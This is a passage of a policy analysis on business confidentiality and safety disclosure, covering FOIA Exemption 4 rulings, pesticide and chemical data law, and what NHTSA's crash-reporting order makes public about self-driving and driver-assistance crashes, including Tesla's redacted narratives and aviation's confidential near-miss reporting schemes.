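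Four of the eleven judges dissented, among them Ruth Bader Ginsburg. One of their objections, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), was that the new rule applied regardless of the nature of the information. The objection is serious for safety information, because the rule treats a voluntary report about a reactor fault the same as one about prices.

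The next change came after the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received through food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. The trial court found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the justices found no competitive-harm requirement in the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, and no good reason to give the word different meanings for voluntary and compulsory submissions. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.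 They did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

The three tests can produce different results for the same document. Suppose a self-driving company has written a report explaining that its software could mistake a frontal collision for a side impact. The company has fixed the fault and has never published the report, which reveals nothing about how the software works. The agency has not said whether it would keep the report private.

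| Test | If the agency required the report | If the company volunteered it |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Probably release | Release, unless doing so would reduce what companies tell the agency |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Probably release | Withhold |
| *Argus Leader* (2019), as the Justice Department applies it | Withhold | Withhold |

The company would struggle to show competitive harm under the 1974 test, because rivals could avoid the same fault but could not copy its software. The 2019 test wouldn't require it to show that harm. The Boeing documents might well have stayed secret under either test, because they described methods that a competitor could use. The change matters most for information that is embarrassing but gives competitors little commercial advantage, which is true of many failure modes.

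An agency can avoid this result by telling companies in advance, in a regulation or notice, that it will publish certain information. Companies then can't reasonably expect that information to stay secret. Legislatures can do the same, and some AI laws specify what developers must publish and what they may redact.

Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that *Argus Leader* has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information about health risks and environmental harm, but she finds promise in two later appeals rulings. Requesters can still use a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which generally lets an agency withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what that interest is. One court, whose reasoning appears in the Department of Justice's summary of *Seife v. FDA* (2020), decided that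 it was confidentiality itself. On that reading, the amendment would almost never stop an agency from withholding business information, because every release ends confidentiality.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, required more in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). The journalist Charles Seife had requested records about the accelerated approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The court held that an agency withholding such information must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests in it. Seife still lost, but the company with the four-page report might find such harm harder to explain than the drug's maker did.

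### When publication becomes a taking

Companies have also argued that the Constitution limits what the government may do with their data. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the chemical company Monsanto relied on it to challenge a pesticide law.

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to disclose most health, safety and environmental data on pesticides, and to use one company's data when judging another's application. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that a trade secret under state law is property, and that its owner loses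 the property once others have the data. But whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study.

Before 22 October 1972, the law did not address disclosure of these studies, so Monsanto could not count on secrecy. From then until 30 September 1978, the law let companies designate trade secrets and guaranteed that EPA would not disclose them. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From October 1978 onwards, Monsanto knew that EPA could publish its safety data, so publication would not be a taking. Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was money, and the Supreme Court ruled that the trial court had been wrong to block EPA from using the law.

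A legislature that wants to publish safety data is therefore in a much stronger legal position if it says so before companies submit the data. Publishing reports that were submitted under a promise of secrecy could be expensive. The facts of a crash that police and bystanders saw are unlikely to qualify as a trade secret in any case, but a labelled archive of near-crashes is much more likely to qualify.

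Advance notice may not always be enough. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of individual cigarette brands. The tobacco companies knew the law's terms, but the judge who wrote the lead opinion did not think Massachusetts had offered them a valuable benefit in return, like the registration EPA had offered Monsanto.

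The 1978 pesticide law gave the public access to companies' findings but restricted competitors' use of them, to address the worry that companies won't pay for research if rivals can use the results for free. A company that registers a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of its data. For other data, a rival can rely on the original company's studies during the first fifteen years only if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator sets the price if they can't agree. EPA may not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent, which makes it harder for those companies to use the studies to win approval abroad.

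### Publishing the findings and protecting the recipe

Congress drew a similar line for industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. Companies can claim confidentiality for much of what they send EPA, but section 14(b) removes that protection from health and safety studies of any chemical that is on the market or subject to TSCA's testing or notification requirements. These studies include toxicology, research on workers' exposure and the underlying data. Section 14(b) does not allow EPA to release information that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. A similar law for self-driving cars would let the public learn that Cruise's software had misread the San Francisco collision, while allowing Cruise to keep its code secret.

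This arrangement works badly if the public can't tell which chemical a study is about. Companies can claim a chemical's specific identity as confidential, and the public may then see only a generic name and an identifying number. Someone who reads that such a chemical damaged the livers of laboratory rats may not be able to find out whether a nearby factory uses it. About 62 percent of the 6,583 cases of confidentiality claims that EPA had subject to review by June 2020 involved a chemical's identity, according to figures republished by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

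The European Union makes companies justify secrecy passage by passage when someone requests the clinical reports behind a drug. These reports describe how a company ran each trial and what it found, including side effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) releases them on request, and in 2015 it introduced a policy of publishing reports on new drugs without a request. PTC Therapeutics tried to stop EMA from releasing a report on Translarna, which, like the drug in Seife's case, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC argued that EMA should presume the whole report was confidential.

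The EU's highest court rejected this argument in *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020). EMA had already redacted some passages. To have more redacted, PTC had to identify the passages and explain specifically how releasing them would harm its commercial interests, and a hypothetical risk was not enough. EU law also allows an overriding public interest to outweigh commercial harm, whereas the trial judge in the 737 MAX case treated public importance as irrelevant.

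PTC's rivals could not use the published report to get a copy of the drug approved in Europe, because EU law bars generic manufacturers from relying on the original company's data for several years. Companies have a better reason to object to publication when the data could help a rival win approval in a country without such rules. Pesticide makers have the same worry, and Congress addressed it by limiting who may receive their data.

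### How much companies over-claim

Marking a page confidential takes almost no effort, so one would expect companies to mark too many. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of companies' notices to EPA about new chemicals contained information the companies claimed as confidential. This doesn't prove abuse, because a company has more information to protect about a new chemical than about an old one.

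Reviews of individual confidentiality claims are better evidence. In 2016, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require companies to justify most claims when they make them. EPA generally reviews every claim about a chemical's identity. For other kinds of information, it reviews every fourth submission, so most of those claims get no initial review.

At first, EPA approved nearly all the claims it reviewed. By late June 2019, according to figures also republished by Bergeson & Campbell, it had approved every reviewed claim in 523 cases, approved some claims in 34 and denied all of them in 15, though companies could still appeal ten of those denials. A year later, the totals had reached 882 approved, 97 partly approved and 602 denied. EPA had denied all the reviewed claims in nearly 60% of the cases it decided that year, up from less than 3% before.

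Companies are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in a year. EPA probably changed how it decided cases, or reached a backlog of weak ones. Some claims for truly secret information may also have failed because the company justified them poorly or not at all. But the early approvals may have been too generous. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for disclosure, examined 667 determinations and found that EPA had approved 97.8 percent of the claims in whole or in part, often giving explanations that the Fund considered exceedingly vague. Across all the decisions to June 2020, EPA rejected at least some claims in 44 percent of cases. That figure is only a rough measure of over-claiming, but it shows that many claims fail when EPA checks them.

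The 2016 amendments also put a ten-year limit on most claims, and the first claims reached it on 22 June 2026. EPA describes the procedure in *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). EPA must give at least 60 days' notice that a claim is about to expire. To extend the claim for up to another ten years, the company must apply at least 30 days before the deadline and justify the extension. If it doesn't apply, EPA may publish the information without further warning. The company therefore has to act to keep the information secret, whereas under FOIA somebody who has never seen the withheld pages has to request them and perhaps sue.

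EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a presentation for companies, confirms that the agency will review every extension request. But for information other than a chemical's identity, a company can ask EPA to rely on the justification it submitted ten years earlier. That weakens the review, which exists because ten years have passed. EPA also can't release the information while its own notice or review is late.

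In *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026), Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on these claims, expects the expiry dates to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. It reports that industry is worried about the paperwork, about keeping track of claims and about staff who have since left. Companies may therefore let some legitimate claims lapse by mistake, so the number of lapsed claims won't accurately measure over-claiming.

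Some companies object even to limited disclosure. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*, a federal court ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted notices about new chemicals under a protective order, which restricts who may see the documents and how they may use them. EPA missed the March 2026 deadline and asked the court to suspend the order to produce the notices. Arkema, a chemical company that had submitted some of them, sued to stop EPA from handing over its confidential information, arguing in part that the protective order's safeguards were too weak.

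### Whether secrecy brings regulators more information

Companies argue that regulators will learn less if safety information can't be kept secret. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in 1974, when it warned that people with necessary information might refuse to cooperate with officials. The same concern applied to the nuclear operators' reports, which INPO chose to share with the NRC, because they depended on plant employees speaking frankly about problems. The NRC could demand such information, but it couldn't easily order employees to be candid, and they might have said less if they expected to see their comments in a newspaper.

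The evidence in court was less convincing. Appeals panels twice found that the NRC and INPO had not shown that publication would do enough damage. The two organizations were better placed than anyone to show that employees would have stopped talking if the NRC had published the reports, though their failure to do so doesn't prove that employees would have kept talking. After the 1992 ruling, they no longer had to prove that publication would do this damage.

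The argument is weaker for information that a company must submit to get a licence. Monsanto kept expanding its research and sending data to EPA after the 1978 law allowed EPA to disclose them, and the Supreme Court cited this as evidence that the company willingly accepted the law's terms. But Monsanto is only one company, and it could have avoided those terms only by giving up the American pesticide market. It also received exclusive use of some data and a right to compensation when rivals used other data. Its behaviour suggests that companies will tolerate publication when the licence is valuable and rivals can't use the data for free, but not that they would volunteer the same information.

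Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee honesty. FAA policy protected Boeing's proprietary data, yet Boeing told the agency that MCAS could activate only during a rare manoeuvre. One employee, realising that it also activated at ordinary flying speeds, wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not then correct what it had told the FAA. It was trying to persuade the agency that pilots needed only a few hours of computer training, which would keep the plane's price competitive, and keeping its documents secret did not remove that incentive.

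A regulator therefore has the best reason to promise secrecy when it wants candid reports that it could not get by ordering companies to submit them. It gains much less from such a promise when it can refuse a licence to a company that won't provide the information. The promise can also be hard to undo, because under *Argus Leader* it helps keep the information from the public, and under *Monsanto* the government may have to compensate the company for breaking it.

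## Which parts of a self-driving crash report are public

An agency avoids many later arguments about confidentiality by announcing in advance what it will publish, as NHTSA has done for crashes of automated vehicles. Under its Standing General Order (SGO), named companies must report certain crashes on a form with fixed fields. They can ask NHTSA to keep three of the fields secret, and NHTSA publishes the others apart from personal details. It does so because police forces and public crash databases already release this kind of information, according to its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order also cites *Argus Leader* and gives companies no assurance of secrecy for the fields NHTSA publishes.

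### Which crashes companies must report

Before 2021, NHTSA heard about crashes involving automation haphazardly, through news reports, the police or companies that chose to contact it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The order now names 106 companies and covers both automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance systems. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must supervise it throughout. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise and the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) features in Tesla owners' cars.

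A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, so it still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash.

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
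| None of these, but a tow truck took a vehicle away | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

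NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and had to file an update within ten days. They had to keep staff on call at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). The amendment also ended reports on the most minor ADS crashes, most duplicate reports from several companies about one crash, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA says the crashes it dropped rarely led to follow-up. A researcher who finds fewer reported ADS crashes after June 2025 has to account for the new threshold before concluding that the cars got safer.

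NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down 39 percent from 31,319 under the previous approval. The components NHTSA lists add up to the new total. NHTSA attributes 5,639 of the 12,111 hours saved to kinds of work it abolished. The rest combines real cuts with better estimates and an expectation that experienced companies report faster, so it doesn't show how much work the amendment itself saved.

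The new total of 19,208 hours is probably too low, because NHTSA allows two hours for each report but no time for companies to examine crashes that turn out not to need one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, points out that manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and damage a year under an older scheme between 2018 and 2022. If each one took half an hour to check, companies would spend another 9,000 hours a year, but this figure is only an illustration because many of those claims concerned cars without driver assistance.

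### What the public files can and cannot show

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets and aims to update them monthly. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists what they contain, including the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the type of road and what the vehicle hit. To protect privacy, the agency removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Otherwise it publishes what companies submit. The reports may be incomplete because companies must report an alleged crash before they have verified the details.

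State governments get the same redacted files as everyone else, because federal law bars NHTSA from sharing confidential material with them. For these reports, the regulators' tier therefore consists only of NHTSA. A state transport official trying to find out why a robotaxi crashed on a local road can learn no more from the SGO than the operator's competitors can.

The files also can't show which company's cars are safest, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one fleet has 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The first has five times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. A reader of the SGO data would see the crash counts but not the mileage needed to calculate the rates.

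Critics and industry both complain about this gap but draw opposite conclusions. The Alliance cites it as a reason to doubt that the data are much use. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA in a letter to require mileage, fleet sizes and reports of some dangerous events that don't end in a crash, such as a car blocking an ambulance (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA had already declined similar requests in May. It regards the order as a way to spot defects early, and it can demand mileage when it investigates. This reasonably describes what NHTSA needs, but passengers choosing between robotaxi services still have no crash rate they can check.

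### The three fields companies may withhold

Companies may claim confidentiality for the automation software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative. To make a claim, the company ticks a box next to the field and sends NHTSA's lawyers a separate letter justifying the claim. In the narrative, it must also bracket the specific passages it wants to protect. NHTSA then withholds the material, even if the claim is weak, until its chief counsel decides whether it is confidential.

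Without the software version, a researcher can count the crashes of a particular car model but can't tell whether they cluster in one release or stopped after an update. Publishing version names gives rivals a small advantage, which a company might object to, because it shows how quickly the company changes its software. However, private owners usually know which version their car has.

The ODD is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. On the form, the company reports only whether the vehicle was inside it. If it was, the system failed at a task it was designed to do, and its makers may need to repair it. If it wasn't, they may need to stop people from switching it on outside those conditions. Readers can guess the answer from the public fields on road type and surface conditions, but only if the company has published the system's limits.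 A competitor could do very little with a yes or no, so this field has the weakest case for secrecy.

The narrative is the company's description of what happened before, during and after the crash. It is the field most likely to describe a failure mode and to reveal something about the design. Without it, a reader knows that a car hit a pole at a certain speed but often can't tell why it did.

### What Tesla's robotaxi narratives revealed

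Tesla's release of narratives it had withheld from its robotaxi crash reports shows how much a narrative can add. For almost a year, Tesla redacted the narrative of every robotaxi crash in Austin, Texas, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility filed detailed ones, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026). Tesla argued that publishing the narratives would harm it financially because competitors could use them to judge its progress. In May 2026, it refiled its older reports with the narratives unredacted.

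Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes each crash. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was standing still. In six, the Tesla touched a stationary object, such as a metal chain, an electricity pole or a parked tow truck. In one, it hit a dog, which ran away. In the remaining two, a remote operator took control after the safety monitor in the car asked for help, then drove the car into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other.

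The redacted report on the fence crash showed that the car hit a fixed object at 8 mph with its automated driving system engaged, causing a minor injury. Readers would reasonably have blamed the software, but a remote human operator had driven the car over the kerb. Other robotaxi companies might want to check their own remote operations for similar faults. The redactions also hid that other drivers had caused many of the crashes, which was evidence in Tesla's favour.

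Tesla was right that competitors could learn something from the narratives, which suggest that its cars had trouble with small or unusual obstacles, especially when reversing. Rivals can test their own cars for the same weakness, but they can't build a better car from that knowledge alone. Tesla launched a new robotaxi model four months after the release, so disclosure does not seem to have set the programme back much. However, Tesla wrote the narratives itself, and NHTSA does not verify them before publishing them.

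### Fatal crashes without an explanation

Tesla still withholds the crash narratives for its Level 2 systems. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the Level 2 reports, about 85 percent of the industry's total. Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports. It also redacted the software version and the answer about the operational design domain (ODD) in nearly all of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

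Lambert and his colleagues at Electrek have been matching these reports to fatal crashes in the local news. The public fields include the city, the month, the vehicle, the road, the speed before the crash and the time of day, and these details are often sufficient to find the police's account. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches from October 2025. In Florida, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at night. A lorry knocked it into a second lorry, and the 43-year-old driver died. In Arizona, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway shortly after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind, killing its driver. Tesla reported that both cars were stationary with the driver assistance system engaged.

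The public files don't show why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, the driver may have fallen ill, or a part may have failed. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell from the files whether both cars ran the same software, or whether Tesla had designed the system for those conditions. If the software did stop them, every other maker of driver assistance systems has reason to test for the same fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further matches to redacted filings. An engaged system didn't necessarily cause the crash, and a reader would look in the narrative to find out whether it did.

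The redactions do little to protect the privacy of people who died, since reporters can identify the crashes from the other fields. The order also directs companies to tailor their claims narrowly and bracket only specific information. The redactions are hard to reconcile with that, because almost any narrative includes facts that the police or other drivers saw. In May, NHTSA said only that it would keep reviewing claims to see whether it could release more. In June, Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency why it lets Tesla redact all the details.

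Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection, but wants the details of a crash on a public road to carry a "heavy presumption of transparency". It also cites its survey of 2,228 American adults, in which 89 percent said that self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. This result shows support for mandatory reporting, which the order already imposes for many crashes, but it doesn't show how many people want the narratives published.

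A better argument for publishing the narratives is that most companies already do. If detailed narratives gave away valuable secrets, Waymo and Ford would probably redact theirs too. Tesla may have more to lose, because it files far more reports and a rival could look for patterns across thousands of them. But outside researchers would use the same patterns to find defects. NHTSA could better protect both interests by splitting the narrative field into a public account of the events and a separate section for engineering details that the company may claim as confidential.

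### The Cybercab file

The SGO limits secrecy to three fields, but when NHTSA questions a company in an investigation, the company can claim that its entire answer is confidential. Tesla did this in an inquiry into the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the certification on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin. NHTSA estimates in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles.

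A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026). The agency asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable and why, what tests or simulations it ran, and whether it used temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them. A Tesla officer must swear that the answers are complete and correct, and anyone who falsifies or withholds information could face up to 15 years in prison.

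Tesla had until 30 September to reply, asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

NHTSA still has Tesla's full answers and can act on them, so the company remains subject to oversight. But Tesla's confidentiality claim covers different kinds of information. NHTSA asked whether the car has an inside rear-view mirror, which any passenger could answer. It also asked where the cars operate, which customers need to know to book one. Tesla's test results and engineering analyses are much more plausible secrets, since they cost money to produce and could help a competitor certify a similar car.

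The case for keeping Tesla's legal reasoning secret is mixed. One federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and Tesla must have some argument for why a car without one complies. A rival could use that argument for free. But it is also a private company's interpretation of a public safety rule, and people who share the road with the car have a strong interest in knowing it. Popa reports similar secrecy in the Netherlands, where the vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised FSD in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

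### What companies publish by choice

Waymo publishes more than the SGO requires. It reports how many miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, a figure missing from NHTSA's files, and compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the places where it operates. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the SGO reports, but they mostly have to trust Waymo for the mileage. The human benchmark also involves judgement, because people don't report every minor collision to the police.

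Tesla also publishes safety statistics, but Markey and Blumenthal's letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, identifies three choices in Tesla's method that make FSD look safer. Tesla compared crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is considerably older and lacks some modern safety features. Finally, it counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas the SGO uses 30 seconds.

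A company that voluntarily publishes a crash rate also chooses when to publish it and what to compare it with. Outsiders can correct for some of those choices if the company releases the counts and definitions behind the rate, but not if it releases only a chart. Waymo's statistics are therefore more useful than Tesla's, although neither replaces a rule requiring every operator to report mileage in the same way.

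### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company has to report only the crashes it has "notice" of. The order defines notice broadly, to include a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news story, whether or not the company has verified it. But it doesn't require the company to look for crashes. This rarely matters for robotaxis, because operators monitor their own fleets, but the manufacturer of a privately owned car may not know that it has crashed.

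Ford learned late of two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system, according to Consumer Reports' account of findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents. Ford collected data from its cars over the air to evaluate how BlueCruise was performing, but had not designed these data-collection programmes to transmit crash data or to meet the reporting order. It learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators got in touch, and its five-day deadline for reporting that crash started only then.

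Differences in how manufacturers learn of crashes distort comparisons between them. A company whose cars automatically report every airbag deployment can file more reports than one that waits for customers to complain, even if its cars crash less often. Tesla's 85 percent share of Level 2 reports probably reflects both its better data collection and how much its customers use the systems. Even automatic reporting can miss the worst crashes, because an impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data.

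A company that wanted fewer crashes on its public record could therefore collect less data. Nothing suggests that Ford did this deliberately, and carmakers have other reasons to want the data. Still, the order puts the heaviest reporting burden on the companies that monitor their cars most closely. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers to identify and report crashes if they are technically able to receive data from their cars or monitor the cars' performance. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying to critics that it already includes information from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about information a company could have received but didn't.

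The proposal would need limits, because almost any connected car could send crash data if its maker redesigned the software, and some owners would object to their cars sending data about them. NHTSA could start more modestly by requiring manufacturers that already receive driving data from a Level 2 system to include airbag deployments in that data. Under that rule, Ford would probably have learned of a severe crash within days, unless the car had lost its connection.

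### The industry's case for reporting less

In its May 2026 comments, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order entirely, but does not ask for more confidentiality. About half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered a system that steers and keeps its distance while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, so an order written for an emerging technology will soon cover most new cars. The Alliance argues that a scheme of that size needs a formal regulation, with public consultation, and that even without Level 2 crash reports, NHTSA would get plenty of safety data from customers' complaints and the older reporting scheme.

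The argument about procedure is good, and NHTSA is planning such a regulation. The argument about other sources is weaker. Reports under the older scheme don't identify which cars had automation, and they arrive only once a quarter. Manufacturers don't have to report a death unless somebody claims a defect was involved. NHTSA says Level 2 reports under the SGO have informed many investigations.

The Alliance also wants to replace the 30-second window with the five seconds used in a United Nations regulation. Companies would then not have to report crashes in which the driver had been in control for some time. NHTSA kept the longer window because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether the system is still on. The UN regulation is broader in one respect, because its reporting provisions cover "safety-critical" occurrences, not only crashes. Companies that adopted all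 of it might have more to report in some cases.

The Alliance's argument about minor damage is stronger. A light bump can break an expensive sensor and push the repair over $1,000, so the threshold catches some trivial crashes. Researchers would lose little from a higher threshold if companies still had to report crashes in which their cars drove into something. The chain, pole and kerb collisions in Tesla's robotaxi reports caused only property damage, but they revealed more about the software than many crashes in which someone else hit a stationary Tesla.

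### Moving the line by law

The Alliance would support a national data repository under NHTSA if the law also barred states and cities from running their own reporting schemes. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill introduced in Congress, provides for a national repository and for safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, focuses on the data companies report, including how far their vehicles travel.

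Publishing mileage would let anyone turn the existing crash counts into rates, and a single number gives rivals little help. A safety case could show why a company believes its car is safe, which crash counts can't, but like the Cybercab file, it would mix public facts and legal arguments with expensive test results. If Congress let companies mark a whole safety case as confidential, the public might again get a single sentence. Requiring a public summary and a reason for each redaction would avoid that.

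NHTSA can also change which parts of a report are public. The current order runs until April 2028, and the planned regulation would give the agency a chance to reconsider all three exceptions. It could, for example, publish the ODD answer and a factual account of each crash, and tell companies before they file that it will do so.

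## Confidential sharing among competitors and regulators

NHTSA's order covers crashes, but nobody outside the company learns of most near-crashes. Aviation has collected reports of near-accidents for fifty years, largely by promising not to reveal who supplied them. The nuclear industry, carmakers and AI developers have also set up confidential schemes. In each scheme, somebody other than the safety regulator holds the information.

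| Scheme | Who submits what | Who holds it | Details removed | Who sees the result | What the submitter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and mistakes | NASA | Anything that could identify the people involved | Everyone | Some protection from penalties |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines send employees' reports and flight data | MITRE, a non-profit | Names of crew and airline | Members and a few regulators | A comparison with similar airlines |
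| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Nuclear plants report problems and admit inspectors | INPO | Little, but ratings stay inside the industry | Plant owners, their insurer and the regulator | Advice, and lower premiums for good ratings |
| Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) | Carmakers list the safety features on each vehicle | MITRE | Names of carmakers, personal details | Everyone sees the combined results | Evidence of how well the features work |
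| Frontier Model Forum agreement | AI developers describe weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | The Forum and its members | Not public | Other members | Warnings from rivals |

### Three layers in aviation

Information about accidents is kept the least secret. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB held three days of public hearings and posted its investigators' presentations online. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the chairwoman gave Congress the board's full analysis, which quotes the helicopter crew's last conversation. The NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings about it.

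Most dangerous moments in flight don't end in an accident, and the person who made the mistake often knows the most about what happened. The FAA began inviting reports of such events in 1975, but soon decided it would learn more if they went to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account, a process called de-identification. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards, and anyone can search the de-identified accounts online.

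The receipt matters because the FAA may hear about the same event from someone else. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

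The third layer, ASIAS, began in 2007 and pools information from whole airlines. An audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), describes how it works. Airlines collect voluntary reports from employees and detailed data from aircraft recorders. They remove crew and company names, then send the records to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE acts as a data intermediary, a trusted third party that receives data from several companies and releases only agreed results. A board of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies decides which studies MITRE may carry out.

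An airline can compare its own record with the combined record of similar airlines, but can't look up a particular rival. By 2013, the pool held more than 136,000 employee reports and data from over 9 million flights. Its membership has since grown from 44 airlines to more than 220 operators, including helicopter and private aviation companies, according to ASIAS. Small operators may gain the most, because many don't fly enough to identify their own risks, as the business aviation association NBAA points out.

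The first ASIAS study looked at alarms that warn pilots they are too close to the ground. Pilots in Northern California were getting more false or overly cautious alarms, and the pooled data showed where else in the country this was happening. A team from government and industry then adopted three measures to address it. Some lessons also reach the public as general safety alerts. In 2014, for example, the FAA used ASIAS information to warn airlines about attempts to take off without extending the wing flaps. Airlines could act on the warning without knowing whose crews had made the mistake.

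### The warnings before the Washington collision

Pilots and controllers had described close calls between helicopters and airliners near Reagan National for years before the 2025 collision. A search of ASIAS found 85 such reports from airline pilots between February 2020 and October 2024. Automated systems had recorded many more close calls. One system recorded helicopters and airplanes coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month.

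The FAA both regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, and its air traffic staff had access to most of this information. But they reviewed the automated alerts mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Of 874 alerts from around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, they classified none as a near midair collision. After a near-collision in almost the same place in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act.

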